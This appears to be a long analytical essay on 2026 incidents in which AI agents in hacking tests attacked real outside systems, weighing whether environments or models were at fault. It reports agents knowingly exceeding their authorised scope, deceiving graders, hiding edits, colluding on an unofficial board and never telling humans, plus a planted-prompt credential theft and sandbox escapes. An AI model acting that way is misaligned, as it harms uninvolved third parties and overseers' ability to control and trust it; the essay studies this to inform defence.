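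At first AISI could not tell whether the model had known that it was dealing with real people. Its researchers returned to the question in November. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model had called its targets "personas" and often gave weak reasons for doing so. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers then replayed the attack with simulated tools and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. When they added enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 pieces of evidence added.

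### Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compared

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but Mythos 5 also had more runs, 43 against 35. Actions are a poor unit for comparing them anyway, because most of the 19 belonged to one agent's sustained effort. Both of Sol's actions occurred in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

Mythos 5: 9 ÷ 43 ≈ 21% of runs

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 ÷ 35 ≈ 3% of runs

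The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs.

Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives about a 2% chance of a split at least this uneven if Mythos 5 and Sol were equally likely to misbehave. That figure assumes the runs were independent, but they were not, because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, and Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had exposed in public. The faulty prompts may also have gone to one model more often than the other. The gap is probably real, but the evidence is too weak to say that one model was seven times as likely to misbehave as the other.

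The two models' actions also differed in severity. Sol used the exposed token to look for a way into the range and opened accounts with outside network providers. It then made a server in its own test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for software in the range, but the setup did not work. AISI classed both actions as unsanctioned because they involved real services outside the range and the task did not require them, though neither was an attempt to deceive a person.

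In the table, the column on enforcement covers only limits on the agent's access to outside systems.

| Case | What the agent was told | What was enforced | How the agent responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6, one run | No internet access; scope not stated | Nothing; internet open by mistake | Could not abort its task, then broke into outside systems |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7, four runs | No internet access; scope not stated | Nothing; internet open by mistake | Wrote that the target was real, assumed it was in scope and continued |
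| Anthropic, Mythos 5, one run | No internet access; scope not stated | Nothing; internet open by mistake | Suspected the internet was real, decided it was simulated and continued until the session timed out |
| Anthropic, research model, one run | No internet access; scope not stated | Nothing; internet open by mistake | Decided the internet was a replica, later recognised a real company and stopped |
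| OpenAI, unnamed model | No internet access | Nothing; internet open by mistake | Took a real website for the target; no account of whether it noticed or stopped |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear | Nothing; internet open by mistake | Broke into an undisclosed company; unclear whether it noticed or stopped |
| AISI, Mythos 5, 9 of 43 runs | Which networks were in scope; no rules for internet use | Isolation from AISI's other systems; internet open on purpose | In the worst run, called real people "personas" and continued after a public warning |
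| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 of 35 runs | Which networks were in scope; no rules for internet use | Isolation from AISI's other systems; internet open on purpose | Used real outside accounts and services to look for a way into the range |

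## The view that the environment was at fault

When Irregular's test network was online by mistake, only a sentence in the prompt separated the agents from real companies. Many people who work in computer security think failures of this kind explain the incidents of 2026. They say the agents did what goal-seeking software does, and the people who built the environments failed to constrain it. They also think headlines about machines breaking free misdirect effort. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic models had no malicious intent and simply pursued their objectives in environments that proved less reliable than expected. It also quotes Salvatore Stolfo, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying that none of the models "went rogue".

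### From open routes to known remedies

The argument starts from the premise that an optimiser, meaning any process that searches for a way to reach a goal, has no preference for the intended way unless somebody builds one in. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, says AI models will use any available means unless their developers explicitly train them otherwise. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, adds that more capable models are better at exploiting even slight errors in an objective.

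Telling an agent not to do something doesn't remove its ability to do it. After his coding agent pushed code without being told to, the programmer who writes Tech Trenches added a rule against this, in capitals, to a file the agent read at the start of every session. The agent then did it again. He blames himself, because he had given the agent permission to push and relied on a written rule to stop it. He also cites AGENTIF, a Tsinghua University benchmark of 707 instructions for agents, on which the best model perfectly followed fewer than 30%. AGENTIF tested models older than the ones in these incidents, so the figure may overstate the problem today, but even a much better score would leave written rules unreliable.

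The third step is that the weaknesses were familiar. OpenAI's sandboxes shared credentials and relied on a package server with wider network access than the agents it served. The machine that OpenAI's agents took over at Modal was running CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. One of the creators of ExploitGym says in The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026) that whoever set up the machine clearly hadn't secured it, since anyone on the internet could reach it. The companies that agents broke into also had ordinary faults, such as weak passwords and services that required no password. Tech Trenches notes that GitGuardian, which scans for leaked credentials, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code in 2025.

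The remedies, like the faults, are old. Infosecurity Magazine lists least privilege, network segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest) and defence in depth (putting further barriers behind the first). According to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, says basic engineering "could have perfectly prevented" the Hugging Face break-in.

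This last step has a gap. An AI developer can repair its own package server, but it can't repair the passwords of every company on the internet. The familiar faults in the victims' systems explain why the intrusions worked, but only the faults that let the agents out matter when a developer is deciding what to fix.

### The quarrel over "rogue" and "escape"

Several writers object to the vocabulary as much as to the diagnosis. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. A column in Fortune (2026) objects to saying that models "escape", as prisoners do, or "hallucinate", when other products would be said to malfunction. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, thinks the word lets companies like OpenAI avoid responsibility.

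People who blame the environment are right that nothing in the records has to be explained by malice, but a model can be at fault without it. Anthropic's September reassessment, as Tech Trenches summarises it, found biased reasoning, in which the model read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, in which it kept pursuing the task even when that led to harm. Neither involves hatred of anyone or a wish to be free, so a model with no malicious intent may still be misaligned.

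Higgins also claims that agents' actions were unexpected but "not restricted". He is writing about later cases, in which OpenAI's agents got into Australian and US government databases after failing to complete their tasks. He relies on a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a review of agents' internet access, but a review doesn't show that no restriction existed. The claim is plainly wrong for the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had cut the sandboxes off from the internet and told the agents which vulnerability to use.

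### Who makes the argument, and what they gain

Some advocates of this view work for companies that sell the remedy. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* is by the chief executive of Coder, which sells environments for developers and their agents. He thinks a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome at Hugging Face. Ziv Karliner, who runs the AI security company Pillar Security, argues in SC Media that a policy an agent is expected to follow is not a control. Ross McKerchar of Sophos, another security vendor, says the Hugging Face break-in is more about containment than about the attacker, and that fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome.

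People who blame the model can also have a commercial interest. *AI Agents Are Learning to Skirt the Rules* (Glinska, 2026) quotes Gavin Aydelotte of SnowCrash Labs, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, as saying that most people miss the risk "in the model itself". Commercial interest is therefore a reason to check both sides' claims, but it does not help in choosing between them.

A network fault is a convenient finding for an AI developer, because engineers can fix it without retraining the model or giving customers a reason to doubt the model. Anthropic's July report favoured this explanation, though the company has since retreated from it, and Meta blamed Irregular's configuration. The diagnosis is embarrassing for Irregular, but one faulty scenario is a limited problem that it can correct.

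Developers can also benefit from the more alarming account. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns that such disclosures also advertise what a model can do. Khlaaf suspects that talk of autonomy helps OpenAI both by making its models look unstoppable and by excusing the company for not doing the basics. She and the developers can both say that the environment failed, but she sees the failure as neglect rather than the mistake they describe.

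Outsiders have trouble deciding between those accounts. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, says in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the companies' explanations are plausible but hard to verify. He said this before METR published its investigation, which covered the week of the attack well but did not examine OpenAI's safeguards.

### The tests connected by mistake

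The argument is strongest for Irregular's tests, where Tech Trenches counts nine incidents: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta. Google confirmed its three on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in public code. Tech Trenches argues that all nine incidents came from one fault in one vendor's environments, and that they looked like a series of escapes because the four companies disclosed them on different days over seven weeks.

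A short formula shows why the diagnosis fits. Let p be the chance that an agent in a given run attacks something outside the test, and q the chance that the attack gets through if it tries. Then

chance of harm in a run = p × q

If Irregular had blocked outgoing traffic, q would have been almost zero, and p would not have mattered. This old, inexpensive measure would have prevented all nine incidents, whatever was wrong with the models.

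Anthropic has since estimated p for one scenario by running a controlled replication of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. So incidents were rare across all of Irregular's tests mainly because agents seldom had the opportunity. People who blame the environment can cite the 82% as support, since it shows an agent using access that was left open. Tech Trenches expresses a wish to read the affair only as a containment story, but counts the figure as evidence against that reading because it shows that the bad reasoning was reproducible. Both readings are sound, because a closed network would have prevented the harm but left the tendency in place for the next tester or customer to discover.

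The 82% figure comes from unusual conditions. The task was to attack something, the agent was wrongly told in the prompt that there was no internet, and the hacking filters were off. Anthropic says the filters on one of its products, Fable 5, would have stopped all three incidents it first disclosed, and that the filters in its coding tools would have stopped two of them. This supports the environment view a little, because the agent cannot switch a filter off. But such a filter is itself a model, and it will sometimes make mistakes.

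Google's incidents count against the view that the environment explains everything. By Google's account, Gemini stopped in all three cases, while Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. The tasks and targets differed, so this is a poor comparison of the models. Still, the open connection explains only how the agents could reach real companies, not why they behaved differently after reaching them.

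### Flaws that nobody knew about

Hugging Face is the harder case, because the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package server, and an administrator can't install a fix for a flaw that nobody has reported. According to Aydelotte, the whole affair involved nine previously unknown flaws.

The Stack concluded from OpenAI's early disclosures that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem. The fuller accounts in August weakened that defence, since they described two agents breaking out of the sandboxes themselves. They also provided the best evidence in this case that the environment was at fault. A single unknown flaw should not have been enough, but it was, because thousands of sandboxes depended on the same server and staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

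Coder's chief executive tried to make the claim that the sandbox was badly built more precise. He used the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public scheme that grades seven layers of a sandbox, from machine isolation to logging. Each layer's strength is scored from 0, meaning no enforcement, to 4, meaning that whatever needs protecting isn't in the sandbox. He gave OpenAI's network boundary a 2, meaning that software enforced it but an operator could reconfigure it. He gave OpenAI's credential handling a 0 or 1. He could not score several layers because OpenAI had not described them.

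The scores support him less than he suggests. The taxonomy treats the threat of data theft as addressed when the file, network and credential layers all reach 2, but OpenAI's network boundary scored 2 and still failed. He bases the low credential score on the credentials the agents used against Hugging Face, which they found on the internet after they got out. The shared credential for the package server would have been a fairer reason. A network score of 4 would mean no network connection, which would have stopped the agents but also kept them from fetching the packages their tasks needed.

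If the boundary has an unknown flaw, p also matters again. Suppose a good boundary fails once in 1,000 attempts. Over 20,000 runs, about 16 agents get through if 82% attack it, while the expected number is 0.2 if 1% do. Because the developer cannot reduce q to zero, it has reason to work on the model as well.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Stolfo said that the models simply pursued the goals assigned to them. This is true of ExploitGym only if the flag was the entire goal, and many agents had acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside the task. The magazine also says that OpenAI's model seems to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle. Telling these agents more about the limits would not have helped, because they already knew them.

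The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes this furthest in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. He accepts that infrastructure and supervision failed totally, but he holds that an AI fails the test when it tries to hack a target it should know is real, whether or not it succeeds. The environment view counts an attempt stopped by a firewall as a success for the firewall. Such an attempt would also have warned people about the model before it did any harm, provided that somebody read the log.

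### Assuming a capable adversary

People who blame the environment reply that security engineers have always had to plan for intruders who know things they don't, so they should plan for agents the same way and stop asking what the agent meant. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that an agent can try 500 lines of attack where a human tries five. Attacks that security teams once set aside as possible but impractical can now happen. Mickens says his colleagues had long urged stronger sandboxes, and that as recently as last year some people called the danger science fiction.

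Treating an agent as an intruder is sound advice, but the need to do so undercuts the claim that the environment alone was at fault. Engineers don't design build servers to withstand attacks by the compiler, because compilers don't attack them. If engineers must take that precaution with an agent, the reason is the agent's behavior.

Sophos concedes this in its first article on the break-in, writing that alignment is not only a problem for AI developers. When a company authorises an agent to attack its systems as a security test, that permission alone does not stop the agent from moving on to the company's suppliers.

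The reply also changes what "known practice" means, because defences that used to be adequate no longer are if once-impractical attacks have become practical. Mickens's own group has published research on new software and hardware to make sandbox escapes harder, which would be unnecessary if existing tools were good enough. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* predicts that robust containment will take years, while AI capabilities advance much faster than computer security. The newsletter uses this to argue for slowing AI development, so its publisher has a stake in the pessimistic estimate. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also cites researchers who say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

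Planning for a capable adversary also burdens companies that never agreed to take part in a test. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* calls Hugging Face "no laggard" in security. The company is worth US$4.5 billion and has a dedicated security team, but the agents still got in. A smaller company could follow the same advice and have much less chance of keeping them out.

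The simplest remedy is a closed network, but some testers don't want to give up internet access. Insurance Journal reports that security specialists are debating whether to connect their test environments to the internet on purpose, because they want to know what these systems can do in the real world. Cappos sees competition as a wider obstacle because it gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. After the break-in, OpenAI did tighten the controls on its infrastructure and said this would slow its research.

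## The view that the model was at fault

A closed network would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have made them less willing to break in. People who blame the model object to that willingness. They think a trustworthy agent that finds an open route, and knows its instructions forbid using it, would leave it alone or report it. People who blame the environment want engineers to shrink D, the set of routes that are open, effective and unwanted, while people who blame the model want an agent that won't take a route it knows is in D.

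The argument depends largely on whether the agent knew its target was out of bounds. An agent that attacks the wrong company because two names match may only be careless, but carelessness doesn't explain why an agent would write that a company is out of bounds and then attack it anyway.

### What the agents wrote about scope

METR had an AI model check samples of 10 to 30 transcripts to find out whether the agents understood that they were doing something unintended. The agents often wrote that they did. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. The samples were small and came from transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion, so they can't show what share of all the agents had such thoughts.

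Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why a model acts, as Anthropic learned when it took Claude's talk of a simulation at face value. But these agents' statements counted against them, unlike Claude's, which excused its actions. The agents also seemed to assume the scorer would not read their reasoning, so they had little incentive to write it for show.

Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Over 90% of the 533 established users of the message board joined the attack. Most of the board's traffic was already about cheating, so this figure shows how cheating agents responded to a more serious step. It isn't the model's overall rate of misbehaviour, because many of the other agents may never have found the board.

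METR did find some restraint. One agent recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and did not take part. Another had a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided against both on ethical grounds but kept using stolen credentials.

A third agent found email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked for consent on the board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving something away, and the agent that had asked complied. The vetoing agent's name on the board, 38148C, suggests that it had also found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract files from the company's servers, so it probably helped start the break-in. These models had learned some ethical limits and could apply them during an attack, which makes it hard to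 argue that they had no concept of a limit.

### Why they carried on

One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Neither reason amounts to permission. The agents did respect a kind of permission, but it came from one another. They developed, and often followed, conventions for putting work on hold and vetoing plans. One agent with access to cloud credentials reasoned that it was free to find out what the credentials gave access to because the board had not prohibited it.

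Among the 100 agents whose motives METR examined, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour and 21 cited a wish to help their peers. Some agents had already volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. This is hard to explain on the environment view, which assumes that an optimiser takes any route to its goal, because ruining its own task brought a volunteer no nearer to its goal. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing and so had little to lose, but they still gained nothing by volunteering.

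OpenAI thinks its models' unauthorised communication grew out of training. It teaches them to cooperate through an official tool, and some also learned to cooperate through improvised channels. During one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

No agent told a human what was happening. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it, or less than 0.5%. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. It is fair to criticise OpenAI if it gave them no obvious way to report, but agents that spent days looking for ways around network controls did not look for one. They also could have stopped trying to get around the controls without reporting anything.

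The agents were also willing to deceive. At least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and one gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking title. Their reasoning about tampering was aimed at the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of plans to avoid detection by humans, though it warns that its searches could have missed some. The records are much stronger evidence that the agents knowingly disregarded limits than that they plotted against OpenAI.

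Anthropic's incidents vary more. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic replayed its runs with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so better instructions might have prevented some of the harm. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse because several times, when something suggested that the internet was real, it wrote that its plan would succeed either way. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

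### How a faulty task teaches a model to search

OpenAI trains its agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. A grader that checks only the result gives the same score to any method that produces it.

In one of two examples OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the hidden copy was stored, used it to access the program, and copied the program into its answer, which the grader rewarded.

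In the other example, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an update time of noon on 22 April 2025. The site had no way to set the time. After searching its environment broadly, the agent found that its browser had administrator rights. It used them to take control of more of the machine and change the time from there, which also earned a reward.

The post shows how a faulty task can teach a general habit:

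1. The tools provided can't produce the result, so every attempt that keeps to them scores nothing.
2. The model's choices vary between attempts, and in a few it looks at what else is on the machine.
3. One of these attempts finds a way through and passes.
4. Training strengthens the actions in that attempt, including the decision to look around.
5. The particular trick may work only on that machine, but looking around can help on any machine, so the model does it more readily the next time a tool fails.

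A simple calculation shows why a small number of faulty tasks may be enough. Let f be the share of training tasks that are faulty, and b the chance that searching the environment leads to a pass on one of them. Let c be the amount by which searching lowers the chance of passing a sound task, because it wastes time. Searching then earns more reward on average than not searching if

f × b > (1 − f) × c

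Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of tasks are faulty and searching succeeds on 30% of those. Searching then raises the overall success rate as long as it lowers the success rate on sound tasks by less than about 0.3 percentage points. A capable model can do better by searching only after the proper tools fail, which brings that loss close to zero. OpenAI found that probing was particularly common when tools or internet access were missing or did not work as expected.

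OpenAI's reviews of past reasoning found that out-of-bounds probing and cheating both rose over part of a training run that contributed to the research model. The rise alone doesn't prove that reward was the cause, because a model also becomes more skilled during training and would find more openings even if its inclinations stayed the same. But OpenAI also knows that its graders rewarded such attempts, so reinforcement is the most likely explanation.

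This evidence partly connects the two views. OpenAI says the research model trained while Artifactory, the shared package server, accidentally provided a message board and a way onto the internet. A leaky training environment therefore helped form the model's habits. OpenAI rebuilt the server in July and erased the notes, but the model still had the habit of looking for a channel, and agents running on it found a new way to leave notes within days.

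Anthropic looked for a similar history behind Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one. The reasoning appeared in some training transcripts, but it did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Reward explains OpenAI's case much better than Anthropic's.

### Mythos Preview's unrequested posts

Better models can make this worse, because a model that breaks limits less often can still do more damage when it does. Anthropic has found its newer models more aligned on most behavioural tests, but warns that their skill at finding unexpected routes to a goal means the risk doesn't necessarily shrink.

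An early example involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026), the document a developer publishes about a model's testing, came out on 7 April. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, recounts that a simulated user asked an early version of the model to escape its sandbox and send a message out. The sandbox was supposed to allow connections to only a few services, but the model found a way to reach the wider internet and emailed a researcher. Without being asked, it then posted details of its exploit on several public but hard-to-find websites to demonstrate its success.

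The escape itself is little evidence of misalignment, because the user had requested it. The posts are stronger evidence, because the researcher already had the message by then and the model didn't need to post anything to finish its task. The posts could also have helped other people escape similar sandboxes. But they are weaker evidence than the Hugging Face records, because the accounts mention no instruction against publishing and the model may have taken proof of success to be part of the request. Anthropic also cautions that the incident doesn't show a full escape from containment, since the sandbox was separate from the system that held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

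Other behaviour in the same round of testing is harder to explain as misreading. According to the news site Futurism, Mythos Preview found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then took steps to keep the edits out of the change history. Such concealment was rare, but it suggests the model recognised the edits as forbidden.

### Reduced safeguards

Defenders of the models can reply that OpenAI had deliberately made its agents more dangerous than its products. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that the models ran without the usual hacking filters and were less likely to refuse hacking requests.

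These changes explain why the agents would attack a target, but not why they disregarded which target it was. A security tester who agrees to break into one building has not agreed to break into the one next door. METR's understanding is also that OpenAI had neither built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour nor trained it simply to help with anything asked.

A classifier that blocks an action doesn't change the model's inclination to take it. Other safeguards, such as the instructions in a product's system prompt, do influence what the model chooses, and OpenAI has since found that its product setup greatly reduces such attacks. The tendency can therefore be reduced, but it can still cause harm. OpenAI says its research workloads often run without product safeguards, and it also tries out its newest models in these runs. Anthropic draws a similar lesson from its own incidents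 and says Claude should behave well even when other protections fail.

### A research prototype

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. The incident may therefore be weak evidence about the models that customers use.

But a product, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. One agent running on it repeated another agent's exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others read protected data. The agents that used leftover keys against OpenAI's own systems on 19 July ran on another internal model. It belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, though OpenAI stresses that the two models had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which it counts as production models.

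Developers can also derive other models from a prototype. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all work with the research model and stopped training and running models derived from it. The objection is a good reason not to assume that products misbehave as often as the research model did, but it doesn't show that the problem is limited to one experiment.

### Cheating and resourcefulness

A harder objection is that developers want agents to find ways around obstacles. OpenAI concedes that shortcuts and hidden efficiencies can be what it wants from an intelligent agent, which makes them difficult to separate from cheating during training. Most of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in version history, which is often good practice outside a test.

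OpenAI also trained the research model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. Persistence helps with difficult tasks that can be solved, but it leads an agent to try stranger and stranger methods when a task is impossible. An agent trained with a grader that rewards only success never learns when to stop.

Although some cases are hard to judge, a task on one test server clearly doesn't permit a break-in at another company, and many of the agents recognized this themselves. The objection works better as an explanation of how the habit forms. During training, a grader has to judge a huge number of attempts, often without information about whether the person who set the task would have minded a particular shortcut. Forbidding too much discourages useful initiative, while allowing too much rewards trespassing.

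Penalizing cheating also works only when the grader catches it. Suppose a cheat earns 1 point if the grader misses it and loses 1 point if caught, while an honest attempt at an impossible task earns nothing. Cheating then scores higher on average than honesty whenever the grader catches less than half of it. A developer can change this by raising the penalty, improving detection, or rewarding an agent for saying that the task can't be done.

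### What the developers changed

In pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, OpenAI plans to add material on safe behaviour by agents, including the risks of unauthorised access, and filter out synthetic data that could teach bad habits. In reinforcement learning, it plans to use additional reward models to discourage misaligned behaviour and to train models to be more honest about their actions and failures. It also plans to make agents more resistant to messages from other agents on unverified channels.

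According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident, partly to strengthen alignment training. OpenAI will also set thresholds for intervening in a training run when misbehaviour appears, and will test models it never intends to release.

Much of this plan changes what training rewards, which is the right approach if faulty tasks taught the habit. It won't remove all the faulty tasks. OpenAI already tries to repair them, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem has a proper solution. So f in the calculation above stays above zero, and the new reward models have to catch the searching that succeeds.

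Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. When it added more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning, biased reasoning fell on a test not used in training. In a replication of Mythos 5's exercise, two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still a poor result for an agent with internet access. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure is hard to apply to real systems.

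Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. The tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. They now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, published when OpenAI released the model in September, says OpenAI's tests show Astra to be less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. It also says that models of Astra's class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning, though the evidence so far comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed them to do so. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

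Outside critics were more doubtful. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Astra is in key ways more aligned than Sol, but warns that a low rate of cheating is not the same as alignment. A model might behave well in a test because it has worked out that it is being tested. Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, examines how often the models reason about how OpenAI will grade them. Sol did this in nearly every run of a honeypot evaluation, which tempts a model with a forbidden opportunity. The post could find only three evaluations in which OpenAI compares Sol and Astra on this measure, and Sol reasons about grading more often in two of them.

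## The view that an agent's reach must be limited whatever the cause

A company that releases an agent has to choose what the agent can access before anyone knows how it will go wrong. Some engineers therefore set aside the argument over models and environments and try to limit the agent's reach, meaning everything it can affect directly or through the services it can contact. They want the limit to hold whether the trouble starts with the model, the user or a stranger. People can accept this view just as readily whether they blame the model or the network for the Hugging Face break-in.

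Anthropic's engineers made the fullest case for this view in May 2026, two months before the break-in. They divide an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Safeguards and training have steadily lowered the likelihood, they write, but the possible damage grows as people give capable agents more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May it routinely gave Claude that much access because its developers got more done that way.

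In their scheme, a user may direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Or an outsider may plant instructions or attack the software around the agent. A boundary in the environment works the same way against all three. If a credential never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there, so the designer doesn't need to predict who might try.

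Let u, m and a be the chances that a user, the model or an attacker sets off a harmful attempt in a given run. As before, q is the chance that an attempt gets through, and L is the loss if it does. As long as the chances are small,

expected loss ≈ (u + m + a) × q × L

Designers rarely know u, m or a, and every new model changes m. They can lower q and L without knowing any of them.

The formula assumes that q is the same for everyone, which is strictly true only if nobody can get past the barrier. A flawed barrier that stops a careless user may not stop an agent that is good at hacking, so the cause matters again. Even then, a smaller L helps, because an agent that breaks through can take only what is on the other side.

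The model's behaviour still matters. In *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, the developer georgebuilds treats sandboxing and alignment as separate problems and wants work on both, because a sandbox only matters after the agent has made a bad decision. Sophos advises security staff to assume that someone has already breached the model layer, and to contain the damage with controls outside it.

### A planted request that worked 24 times in 25

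In February 2026, in a test Anthropic ran on its own staff, a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the prompt read like routine instructions, but one of the setup steps was to read the file that held the employee's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. In 25 tries with the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

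All 25 tries used one prompt written to succeed, so the result doesn't show how often Claude falls for such requests in general. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of planted instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. But Anthropic's defences in the model are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, and in this case the request came from the user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script.

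The theft is hard to assign to a single cause. An outsider wrote the prompt, an employee trusted it, and a model did not refuse to carry it out. A rule blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped all 24 thefts, whichever of the three was to blame, and so would keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach. Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic describes it, lets the agent read files but denies network access by default, so protection against this theft would depend mostly on the network rule.

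Afterwards, the staff shared the prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive string of text to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### What each kind of isolation separates

A program needs the operating system's kernel, the core that controls the machine, for nearly everything it does outside its own memory. It makes a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The main kinds of sandbox differ in which calls they allow and which kernel handles them.

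A process sandbox runs the program on the host machine, where the host's kernel refuses some of its system calls. Claude Code uses this kind of sandbox. Process sandboxes start quickly, but a flaw in the kernel can expose everything the kernel protects. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a process sandbox they built for agents and explicitly assume that the host kernel is sound.

A container gives a group of programs its own files, process list and network connections, but the programs still use the host's kernel. Containers can also include things the agent doesn't need. Kubernetes is a system for running containers across many machines. Red Hat (2026), which sells a platform for running agents, points out that Kubernetes by default gives containers a token for contacting its own controls. Most agents have no use for the token, and an intruder who takes over the agent can use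 it to move on to other machines.

gVisor, an open-source program from Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. It runs as an ordinary program (in "user space") and answers most system calls itself, so the code inside has much less contact with the host's kernel. Some build tools run more slowly on gVisor, or don't run at all.

A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An agent that takes control of that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. The two OpenAI agents that broke out of their sandboxes on 9 July were still inside virtual machines.

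| Isolation | What it separates | What the code still shares | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Chosen files, connections and system calls | The host's kernel and much of its file system | 6–30 ms |
| Container | Files, processes and network connections | The host's kernel | 300 ms |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Most system calls | The host's kernel, for the calls gVisor makes | 200 ms |
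| Small virtual machine | The whole operating system, including its kernel | The hypervisor and the physical hardware | 100 ms |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, whose own product is the fastest in the table. These times matter because agents run many short commands. An agent that starts a fresh sandbox for each of 100 commands spends 0.6 seconds on start-up at 6 ms each, and 30 seconds at 300 ms each. Keeping one container open for the whole task avoids the delay, but anything one command leaves behind can affect the next.

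Even strong isolation doesn't control what code sends out. A virtual machine with an open internet connection and a password inside it protects the host, but code running in it can still send the password out. According to georgebuilds, this arrangement is the most common and gives its owners a false sense of security.

### Files, connections and credentials
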